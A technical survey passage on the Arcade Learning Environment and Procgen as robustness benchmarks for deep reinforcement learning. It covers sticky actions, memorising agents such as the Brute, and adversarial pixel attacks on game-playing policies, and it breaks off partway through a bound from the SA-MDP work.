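# Atari and Procgen as robustness benchmarks for deep reinforcement learning

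## The two benchmarks and the kinds of robustness they test

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) and Procgen are collections of video games on which researchers train and test deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn to act by trial and error. The ALE runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Procgen has 16 newer arcade-style games with levels generated by a program.

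Researchers also use the two suites to test whether an agent that plays well keeps playing well when something changes. They call this robustness, but the term covers at least five different properties, and an agent can have one while lacking another. A claim that an agent is "robust on Atari" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the tester changed.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

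An agent and its environment take turns. The environment is in some *state*, which for an Atari game is essentially the contents of the console's memory. The agent sees only an *observation*, here a picture of the screen, and chooses an *action*, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that in Atari equals the change in the game score. This repeats until the *episode* ends, usually when the player loses the last life.

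The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network. The *return* is the total reward from one episode. It is the main number in most results tables, but it can be misleading. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that in some games an agent can raise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would see as the aim of the game.

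Training usually aims to maximise the discounted return, in which a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate point. The final evaluation adds up the rewards without any discount. Machado and colleagues report that agents still generally do better on the undiscounted score when they train on the discounted one, which penalises delay in scoring.

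### Atari as the agent meets it

Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced the ALE in 2013. It wraps an Atari emulator so that a program can send joystick actions and read back the screen and the score. The raw screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, has a 128-colour palette, and refreshes 60 times a second.

Hardly anyone trains on that picture. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the DeepMind paper that introduced the agent DQN, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110×84 and cropped it to an 84×84 square around the playing area. They cropped it because their graphics-card code for image processing accepted only square inputs. Later pipelines keep the 84×84 size but resize the whole frame to fit instead of cropping it. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value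 Dynamics* (2026), for example, still uses 84×84 greyscale images.

Under *frame skip*, the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between. Emulating a frame takes much less computation than a pass through the network, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same time. But skipping frames can hide objects that blink. In Space Invaders, a skip of four matched the blinking of the lasers so closely that they vanished from the agent's input, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of three for that game. Atari programmers could draw an object on every other frame because the phosphor of a 1970s television kept it glowing in the meantime, but the agent's input doesn't preserve that glow. A common later remedy, which *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes, is to take the brighter value of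 each pixel across two successive frames.

A single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The usual pipeline therefore stacks the last four processed pictures into one input of 84×84×4 numbers. With frame skip, those four pictures span 16 frames, about a quarter of a second.

An Atari agent chooses from up to 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. Some games need as few as four actions.

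Mnih and colleagues also clipped rewards during training. One game may give a single point for a hit and another several hundred, so they replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, which let them use a single learning rate for all games. As a result, the agent cannot tell a small reward from a large one. Researchers then evaluate it on the real score, so an agent may look weak simply because it pursued many low-scoring targets when a few high-scoring ones would have earned more points.

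The number of Atari games used has varied. Mnih and colleagues began with seven, papers from around 2015 used 49, and Machado and colleagues used 60. The usual full set today has 57.

Some Atari papers count training in frames and others in agent steps. With the usual frame skip, one step is four frames. The traditional training budget of 200 million frames is therefore 50 million steps, or about 38 days of continuous play. The common cap on one episode, 108,000 frames, is 27,000 steps, or half an hour of play. The "100K" in the low-data test Atari-100K refers to steps, so the test allows 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play.

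### Procgen as the agent meets it

Every episode of an Atari game starts from the same state, and in almost all games the same actions then lead to the same outcome. *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of Procgen, questions whether agents learn a relevant skill from such games or approximately memorise a route.

Procgen generates each level from a numbered seed. The same seed always produces the same level, and a new seed produces a new one. The generator controls the layout, the graphics and backgrounds, and where and when objects appear. In Maze, it creates a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 cells and places a piece of cheese in it. In BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, it determines when and where each fish appears. The seed also determines the seemingly random behavior of the enemies in Chaser, a game similar to Ms. Pac-Man. Repeating the same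 actions in the same level therefore always gives the same result, so all of Procgen's variety comes from differences between levels.

In all 16 Procgen games, the agent receives a 64×64 colour image and chooses among 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). Frames are not stacked by default, because Cobbe and colleagues found that stacking barely affected performance.

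Each Procgen game has an easy and a hard setting, which draw levels from different distributions. Difficulty varies a lot between levels in both settings, so an agent on the hard setting will still meet some simple levels. Training on the easy setting takes about one-eighth of the computation. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 percent of the levels in each game are solvable, but they do not guarantee that every seed produces a solvable level.

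Procgen papers measure training in timesteps, each of which is one decision by the agent. The standard run on the hard setting is 200 million timesteps, a number taken from Atari practice, but it contains four times as many decisions as 200 million Atari frames.

### How DQN and PPO learn

Most results on these suites come from algorithms derived from DQN (deep Q-network), which learns how much each action is worth, or PPO (proximal policy optimization), which directly learns how often to take each action.

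A DQN network takes in the observation $s$ and gives out one number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$: its estimate of the discounted return if the agent takes $a$ now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Training rests on a consistency condition. The value of an action now should equal the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next observation $s'$. The loss is the squared violation of that condition:

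$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\theta^-$ is an older copy, which training keeps fixed for a while so that the target does not shift with every update. Suppose the network in Pong estimates the value of "move left" as 0.50. The agent moves left, receives no reward, and reaches a position whose best action has a value of 0.60. With $\gamma=0.99$ the target is 0.594, so the update raises the 0.50 slightly. Over millions of updates, the value of a point spreads back to the moves that led to it.

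The agent stores recent transitions in a memory, which held a million frames in the 2013 version, and trains on small random batches drawn from it. Successive frames look almost identical, so training on them in order would skew the network towards whatever the agent was doing at the time.

Under the ε-greedy rule, a DQN agent moves at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training and set it to 0.05 for testing. This ε is unrelated to the ε that measures pixel changes in adversarial attacks. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and QR-DQN, which estimates a distribution of returns for each action, also choose the action with the highest value, so they count as DQN-style agents.

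A PPO network has two outputs: a probability for every action, and a single number that estimates how much return to expect from the current observation. The agent plays a stretch of the game by sampling from its probabilities. It then works out an *advantage* $\hat A_t$ for each action it took, which is positive if things went better than the estimate and negative if they went worse. Good actions should become more likely and bad ones less. The danger is overdoing it on one batch of experience, and the objective of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, guards against that:

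$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

PPO maximises this quantity, so the loss is its negative. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and $c$ is the clip range, typically 0.2 (written ε in the original paper). If an action had probability 0.30, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.36 when the advantage is positive, and decreases below 0.24 when it is negative. Because the formula takes a minimum, the clip has no effect when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, and the full gradient pulls the probability back. In practice, the objective also includes a term that trains the return estimate and one that keeps the action probabilities from concentrating on a single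 action too soon.

On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues found that a clip range of 0.2 raised the score from −0.39 without the clip to 0.82, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clip is still a rough safeguard. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it acts only on observations in the current batch, and that an update can shift the policy a long way on observations outside it. Robustness depends on how the policy behaves on those outside observations.

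PPO and DQN both leave researchers some choice in how a trained agent selects actions during a test. A researcher can let a PPO agent sample from its action probabilities or make it always take the most likely action, and can keep DQN's occasional random moves or turn them off. This choice is the *action rule*, and it can change the same network's score.

### Two encoders

The early layers of the network, which turn pixels into features, are the *encoder*. Two designs account for most published results.

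The Nature-CNN gets its name from the journal *Nature*, where Mnih and colleagues published the full-scale DQN in 2015. It has three convolutional layers, each of which slides a set of small filters across the picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists them: 32 filters of 8×8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, then 64 filters of 4×4 that move two at a time, then 64 filters of 3×3 that move one at a time. A dense layer of 512 units follows. (The 2013 network was smaller still, with two convolutional layers and 256 units.)

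The other encoder comes from *IMPALA* (2018), a paper about spreading training across many machines, and is named after that paper. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three stages, each with a convolution with 3×3 filters, a pooling step that halves the width and height of the image, and two residual blocks. Each residual block adds the output of a pair of convolutions to the pair's input. The encoder has fifteen convolutional layers, compared with three in the Nature-CNN. The three stages reduce a 64×64 Procgen image to an 8×8 grid with 32 channels, and the network then flattens these 2,048 numbers and maps them to 256 features.

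The choice of encoder matters a great deal on Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues found that the Nature-CNN "almost completely fails to train" there, while versions of the IMPALA network with two or four times as many channels did better in training and on new levels. Comparisons between Atari and Procgen results therefore often involve different encoders as well as different suites.

Image size also affects performance. At 64×64, it is hard to see which way the player's fish faces in BigFish. Trumpp and colleagues re-rendered all 16 Procgen games at several sizes without changing the rules or levels. Sharper images helped most in games with small or distant objects. In the easy setting, the standard IMPALA encoder mostly failed to use the extra detail. A variant that averages over the image grid instead of flattening it scored 28 percent higher than the standard encoder when each used its best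 combination of image size and network width. Some failures that look like brittle decision-making may occur because the image is too coarse to show the hazard.

### Five questions under one word

The sources use "robust" differently. Machado and colleagues call an agent robust if it responds to what is on the screen and so withstands small random perturbations. For Cobbe and colleagues, a robust policy performs well across everything the level generator varies. Schulman and colleagues call an algorithm robust if it succeeds on many problems without retuning. This is a property of the training method and does not indicate how well a particular trained agent handles unexpected conditions.

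For trained agents, the tests on these two suites address five separate questions.

| Does good play survive... | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| random disturbance? | Chance events enter the game, such as sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action | Rules, graphics and goal |
| worst-case pixel changes? | An attacker searches for the most harmful small change to the image, within a limit per pixel (the perturbation budget) | The game itself |
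| changed graphics or rules? | Colours, backgrounds, enemies or the way the game responds | The general task, more or less |
| unseen levels? | The seed | The game and the generator's settings |
| separation of goal and cue? | The intended goal moves away from something that always accompanied it in training | What the player can do, and what earns reward |

Random noise is in one sense a weaker form of worst-case pixel change, since an attacker could always choose a change that noise might have produced, but the difference in their effects is very large. A Procgen image consists of 12,288 numbers. Random noise changes each of them in an unrelated direction, so the effects on the network largely cancel, while an attacker can choose every change so that the effects add up.

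CoinRun, the oldest of the Procgen games, shows how an agent can be robust in one way but not in another. The player starts at the far left of a level, must get past saws, moving enemies and chasms, and earns the reward by collecting a coin at the far right. Training could produce an agent whose policy amounts to going right and jumping over whatever is in the way.

This agent collects the coin on nearly all of a thousand levels it has never seen, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. If the game occasionally repeats an action, some jumps come a step late, but an agent that tends to jump with a little room to spare still mostly lands safely and passes that test too. If the coin is moved to a ledge halfway along an ordinary level, however, the agent runs past it to the wall. It can still jump as well as before, but it never learned to seek the coin. No score on ordinary levels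 could have revealed this, because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward there.

Conversely, an agent might learn to steer towards the coin wherever it lies, but memorise the obstacles in its few hundred training levels. It would still reach the coin if the coin were moved on one of those levels, but would fail at the first chasm on a level generated from a new seed. Either agent might also fail to jump a chasm because someone altered the image by an amount no human would notice.

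An agent that passes a hard robustness test may still fail an easier one, so each kind of robustness needs its own test. A benchmark suite that suits one kind may be useless for another.

### Why these games became the testbeds

Low compute requirements are a large part of why robustness studies use Atari and Procgen. A study has to train agents on many games, repeat each run with several random seeds, and test every agent under several conditions. Procgen runs at thousands of steps per second on a single CPU core, including rendering. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that training PPO on one game for 200 million steps takes about 24 GPU hours and 60 CPU hours. Atari emulation also takes little compute, though Machado and colleagues considered 200 million frames a significant computational burden.

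Pixel input also helps, because the agent has to find the ball or the enemy in the image. A tester can therefore recolour or attack the image without changing the underlying game. This would not be possible if the agent received a list of object positions instead.

Both suites offer varied games, but the games have different origins. Machado and colleagues see an advantage in Atari's games because independent developers made them without any learning algorithm in mind, which keeps the experimenter's bias out of the tasks. Procgen lacks some of that advantage because reinforcement learning researchers designed its games and calibrated the difficulty so that their baseline agents would make significant progress.

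Researchers also follow precedent. Rerunning older methods takes a lot of compute, so they copy the established set-up to compare their numbers with published ones, and each new paper that does this reinforces the precedent. Klein and colleagues follow this common pattern by testing PPO on Procgen and a relative of DQN on five Atari games. This makes results easier to compare, but it also ties each algorithm to its own suite, so a difference between the algorithms can be mistaken for a difference between the games.

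Unlike the standard Atari set-up, Procgen cleanly separates training from test. A researcher can train on one set of seeds and test on others while keeping the rules, controls and generator unchanged, so a drop in return has few explanations besides the new levels. The ordinary Atari protocol trains and tests an agent on the same game from the same starting state. Cobbe and colleagues regard remedies such as sticky actions as superficial, because the agent still keeps meeting nearly identical states. But testing whether an Atari agent is reacting to the screen or replaying a memorised sequence requires some variation, and randomness is the easiest kind to add.

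## Random disturbance and memorised play in Atari

The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of randomness, and the original ALE added none, so the same actions almost always lead to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues mention that a reset could leave some games with slightly different timer or memory values, but the ALE contains code that removes this variation.

The original ALE is deterministic, so a list of button presses that once earned 5,000 points will earn 5,000 points again, even if the player never looks at the screen. Playing from such a list is *open-loop* control. A *closed-loop* player picks each action in response to what it sees, so it may be able to recover when the game unfolds differently. On the original ALE, either kind of play can produce a high score.

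### The Brute

Some of the researchers behind the 2013 ALE paper developed an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It has no neural network. It stores a tree of everything it has tried, in which the root is the start of the game and each node is one exact history of actions and screens. After every episode the Brute works backwards along the path it has just played and updates the value of each action on it:

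$$\hat q(h,a)=r+\max_{b}\hat q(h',b)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the action taken, $r$ the reward that followed and $h'$ the history extended by that step. Actions the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity, so $\hat q$ is the best total it has achieved from that point, and a lower bound on the best possible total. One try is enough to learn what an action does, because the same action after the same history always has the same result.

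In the next episode, the Brute replays its best sequence with occasional random deviations. If a deviation leads to a higher total reward, the new path becomes the best sequence. The Brute deviates less at nodes it has visited often, which concentrates the search on extending a promising game instead of reworking its opening. This suits Atari because a single action usually matters little.

In an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then compared it with DQN on five games, running each for 50 million frames, first without sticky actions and then with them at a probability of 0.25. They averaged the scores over the last 100 training episodes.

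| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scores about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but it scores far lower than DQN in the other three games. With sticky actions, the Brute keeps about 4 percent of its Asterix score and 10 percent of its Space Invaders score. DQN's largest drop is 11 percent, in Asterix, which is less than the standard deviation across its five deterministic runs.

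Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially. This slightly understates the effect on the third method they tested, a linear learner with hand-designed image features, which lost 18 percent in Asterix and 19 percent in Space Invaders, though both losses were far smaller than the Brute's.

The sticky scores come from agents that also trained with sticky actions. They show that DQN can learn under this disturbance, but not how a DQN agent trained in the deterministic game would perform if the disturbance appeared only at test time. Hausknecht and Stone came closer to that question in 2015 with networks whose weights they evolved instead of training by gradient descent. The version evolved without randomness did better than the version evolved with some randomness in the deterministic games, but worse under several mild forms of noise.

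Memorised play still works when the randomness is off. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a depth-first search that copies the state of deterministic Frogger at every frame and tries each of the five actions. From the sequences the search found, the paper estimates that a naive policy could score 32 to 36 with the default four lives.

### Earlier remedies

Researchers had seen the problem before 2017 and had tried several ways of adding variety.

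The 2015 version of DQN was tested with *no-op starts*, in which each episode began with a random number of "do nothing" actions, from 0 to 30. This blocks the simplest replay, because the memorised presses now come at the wrong time. But there are at most 31 different openings, and the game is deterministic once the agent takes over, so a memorising agent could in principle store a sequence for each opening. The effect varies by game, and in Freeway the no-ops change nothing.

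*Human starts* put the agent into positions sampled from a person's play. These positions vary far more than those reached after a few idle frames, but the game is still deterministic from there, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute perform well with either kind of start. Someone also has to choose the positions, which can bias the test and make scores hard to compare. For example, a full game of Pong allows 21 points, but an agent that starts late in the game cannot reach that total.

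*Random frame skips* make each action last a random number of frames, so the uncertainty continues throughout the episode. OpenAI's Gym library used this method, with two, three or four frames per action. It is the method most similar to sticky actions because it changes the timing of actions but not which action is chosen. Machado and colleagues object that it forces every agent to use frame skipping, so the agent cannot respond to anything that happens during an action. They also object that the agent has perfect reaction time, because a new action always takes effect immediately, and that the discount on future reward becomes random, because steps vary in length.

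A tester could instead replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but in a game like Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, the agent can lose a life from a single wrong hop. The random moves in DQN's ε-greedy rule do not solve the problem either, because they are part of the agent, and a memorising agent can leave them out.

### The sticky-action rule

Sticky actions leave the game and the agent's choices alone and interfere only with the connection between them. At each frame $t$, if the agent has chosen action $a$ and the emulator last executed $A_{t-1}$, the emulator executes

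$$A_t=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

where $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, usually 0.25. If the two actions are the same, the rule has no effect, so an agent that holds the joystick to the right for a second notices nothing. The rule matters only when the agent changes its action.

Suppose a Space Invaders agent with a frame skip of 4 has been moving left and now chooses to move right. The emulator makes a fresh draw on each of the four frames until the new action gets through, after which the old one is gone. For the change to arrive at least $k$ frames late, the first $k$ draws must all go against it, which has probability $0.25^k$:

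| Delay of at least | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 25% |
| 2 frames | 6.25% |
| 3 frames | 1.6% |
| 4 frames (the agent's whole step) | 0.4% |

The mean delay is one third of a frame, the sum of $0.25^k$ over all $k \geq 1$. The agent loses a complete decision about once every 256 times it changes action.

These figures follow from the rule, but they disagree with a formula that Machado and colleagues print just below it. They give the probability of exactly $k$ repeats as $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$, whereas their rule implies $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. With a stickiness of 0.25, the printed version would let only a quarter of new actions through at once, and the mean delay would be three frames, nine times too long. It also contradicts their own remark that the desired action has a 25 percent chance of *not* happening right away. The two probabilities appear to have changed places.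 The slip does not affect their experiments if the software followed the rule as stated. (Those experiments used a frame skip of 5, which makes losing a whole decision rarer still, at about 0.1 percent.)

At 60 frames a second, a third of a frame is less than six milliseconds. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the ALE, reports in its documentation (*Environment Specifications*) that 0.25 was the highest stickiness at which human play-testers could not detect any delay.

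Such a small disturbance ruins the Brute because the delays accumulate. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has a $0.75^{20}$ chance, or about 0.3 percent, of running without a delay, and an agent that changes direction at every other decision makes 20 changes in under three seconds. One late frame may change the screen by only a pixel or two, but the resulting history is not in the Brute's stored data, so nothing it has stored applies. DQN receives almost the same image as before and will usually choose a similar action.

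Sticky actions should add little difficulty for an agent that watches the screen, because it can also protect itself from unwanted repeats. In Q*bert, an agent that has just hopped towards the edge can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the old action will very probably have stopped by then. If each action instead had a random delay that the agent could not cancel, the old action would continue and might carry the player off the pyramid.

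### What happened to published scores

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) trained DQN and a simplified Rainbow with and without sticky actions in *Dopamine*, a software package with compact versions of DQN-style agents. Sticky actions usually lowered the learning curves, although Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN either way, which Castro and colleagues took as a reason to turn sticky actions on by default.

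Rankings are not always so stable. In another comparison, Castro and colleagues ran four agents in Seaquest, first with each agent's published settings and then with Dopamine's common settings for all four. With the published settings, C51 led by a wide margin and Rainbow beat IQN. With the common settings, IQN led from early in training. Sticky actions were one of the changes, but exploration rates and the rule for ending an episode also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sticky actions.

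The best-known figure on the subject also fails to isolate the effect of sticky actions. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, retrained Rainbow under the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and the human world record 100 percent, Rainbow's median over 58 games was 2.61 percent, compared with 4.20 percent from the original paper's scores. The drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. But Toromanoff and colleagues changed three rules at once. They added sticky actions, stopped telling the agent when it lost a life, and gave it all 18 actions in every game. They also averaged 100 consecutive training episodes, whereas the original paper reported the best version of the agent found during training.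 Most of the 58 games had only one training run.

Their proposed standard, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning), keeps those rules and removes the usual limit on episode length. Under a 30-minute cap, several strong agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived until time ran out. SABER lets an episode run for up to 100 hours but ends it after five minutes without a reward, partly because an emulator bug can freeze BattleZone indefinitely. The same conditions, including sticky actions, apply in training and testing.

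### Current defaults and current practice

Most researchers load Atari games through Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, where the version of a game determines whether actions are sticky. The Farama Foundation's current documentation lists two versions. Games with names ending in "-v5" have a stickiness of 0.25 and a frame skip of 4. Those with names ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" have a stickiness of zero and leave frame skipping to the user's code. The documentation describes the "NoFrameskip-v4" version as the most popular, although it does not use the recommended stickiness setting.

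Even "v5" can refer to more than one set-up. Older Farama Foundation documentation lists it with a frame skip of 5 and all 18 actions, as in the 2017 experiments, while the current documentation lists a frame skip of 4 and only the actions that have an effect in the game. The stickiness is 0.25 in both.

No-op starts are also still used. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that most implementations still default to a maximum of 30. Without no-op starts, an agent that always takes its top action in a deterministic game would play 100 identical test episodes, and the average would contain no more information than a single game.

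Recent papers differ in their use of sticky actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) follows the 2017 recommendations in full across 57 games, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and episodes that end only when the game does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) turns sticky actions off for its main tests, which compare agents on normal and altered games, so that random delays do not obscure the effect of the alterations. It reports results with sticky actions separately, which is sensible because the two tests measure different things.

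*AtariBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on 20 Atari games in 30-second runs, disables sticky actions to remove randomness. This probably matters less than it would for DQN, because a model that has not practised a game thousands of times has had little opportunity to memorise a sequence of actions for it. These papers are too few to establish which practice is more common, but a reader cannot assume from a paper's date that it uses sticky actions.

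### What a good score under sticky actions establishes

An agent that scores well with sticky actions over long episodes must be using the screen to correct for small errors in timing, rather than replaying a fixed list of button presses. The test was built to separate these two kinds of agent, and it does so clearly on the five games above.

Sticky actions disturb only the agent's own inputs. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark with modified versions of Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist, distinguishes randomness that depends on the agent's actions from randomness that does not. Sticky actions belong to the first group, so they can delay a jump but cannot make an enemy appear somewhere new or a ball change course by itself. An agent could handle every delayed jump and still have no useful response to such events.

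Cobbe and colleagues' objection about nearly identical states is broader, and they supported it by training agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels. Sticky actions can delay an agent's moves in Ms. Pac-Man, but they don't change the walls of the first maze. An agent can learn one good route through that maze and the small corrections that keep it on the route, and testing it with sticky actions will not show how little else it has learned.

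The strength of the objection depends on the game. In Breakout, the angle of a bounce depends on where the ball hits the paddle, so a paddle that arrives one frame late can send the ball somewhere else, and after a few more bounces the wall of bricks may look quite different from the last attempt. These new situations still have the same bricks, colours and rules, however, and an agent that trained for 200 million frames has probably seen many like them.

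## Adversarial changes to the pixels

Unlike sticky actions, which randomly interfere with what an agent does, an adversarial attack alters what it sees. On every frame, the attacker calculates which small change to the picture will do the most damage.

These attacks slightly alter the image the agent sees and leave the game unchanged. In Pong, for example, the ball keeps its position and course, and the rules and rewards stay the same. Most studies scale pixel brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Common budgets are 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. A budget of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which a human player would not notice. Most attacks are *white-box*, meaning the attacker has a full copy of the agent's network.

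### The one-step attack and PGD

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient of the loss to change the picture so that the loss goes up, whereas training changes the weights to bring it down. The loss here is $J(\theta,x)=-\log p(a^*\mid x)$, where $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers when it sees the original picture. Raising $J$ makes that action less likely. The attacker doesn't need to know the best move, but the method assumes that the agent's original choice was good.

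The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down. If the network's output were a weighted sum of the 84×84×4 = 28,224 input numbers, with weights of equal size, FGSM would move it by 28,224 times the effect of changing one number by ε. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only √28,224 = 168 times that effect.

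Real networks are not weighted sums, and the best direction can change as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^k)\big)\Big),\qquad k=0,\dots,K-1$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With a budget of 3/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 can rise to at most 103, though later steps may lower it again. Attacks in studies of Atari agents usually take ten steps per frame.

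Both attacks are *untargeted*, meaning they push the agent away from its preferred action regardless of whether the replacement is disastrous or just as good. They also treat each frame separately, without accounting for the rest of the game. A better attack might lower the score further, so the score under these attacks is only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case score.

### The first attacks on game agents

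Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used FGSM to attack agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO. A3C learns action probabilities from many copies of the game running in parallel. Like its successor PPO, TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained five agents for each combination of game and algorithm and attacked up to three of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C in Seaquest, produced only one agent good enough to attack. Each reported score is an average over ten episodes.

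DQN chooses the action with the highest value. Its choice changes only when another action overtakes that one, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the action values into probabilities to calculate the attack, but the agent still chose its actions as before.

They also compared three ways of measuring the size of a change to $d$ input numbers:

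| Limit | What the attacker may do | Best one-step change |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Move every number by at most ε | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$ |
| $\ell_2$ | Make a change of total length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt d\;\nabla_x J/\lVert\nabla_x J\rVert_2$ |
| $\ell_1$ | Spend a total of $\varepsilon d$ in any way | Spend it all on the numbers with the steepest slopes |

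At ε = 0.001, an $\ell_1$ attack can change the pixel values by a total of about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one. $\ell_1$ attacks did the most damage for a given ε, though a person could see them.

The $\ell_\infty$ attack at ε = 0.001 still cut returns by half or more in many cases, which shows how sensitive the networks are. A change that small is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the picture in that format would round it away. An attacker therefore could not deliver it by altering the screen and would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software.

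All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents. DQN agents were more susceptible than the others, especially to $\ell_\infty$ attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the agents used the same network design, so the difference can't be due to the encoder. This ranking is tentative, though, because there were at most three agents per combination and ten episodes per score.

Huang and colleagues then ran *black-box* tests, in which the attacker had no copy of the target network and calculated the changes on a different one. These changes were less effective than white-box attacks, especially when the two networks were trained with different algorithms, but even then they lowered the score significantly in most games.

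### The state-adversarial decision process and SA-DQN

Training on attacked frames is the obvious defence, but early attempts largely failed. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues retested a 2017 method that attacked half the frames during training. Under PGD at 1/255, its agents scored −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, and 9 in BankHeist, down from 1,126 without an attack.

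Zhang and colleagues defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP), which adds an adversary $\nu$ to the standard model of an agent and its environment. The adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\nu(s)$, but the game continues from $s$. In their Atari experiments, $B(s)$ contains every image within ε of the real one.

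Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the strongest adversary's effect follows from a recursion much like the one behind Q-learning. Finding the best policy is harder, as they show with a toy game of three states and two actions. Without an adversary, the best policy earns one point on every step, for a total of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the adversary can disguise any state as any other, it can make this policy choose wrongly every time and earn nothing. An agent that picks its actions at random earns 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it sees. A policy with some randomness can therefore beat every deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary decision process. They also prove that there may be no single best policy, because protecting one state can mean giving up value in another.

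They can still limit the damage. For any policy $\pi$, the largest loss of value under the strongest adversary is at most

$$C\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad C=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

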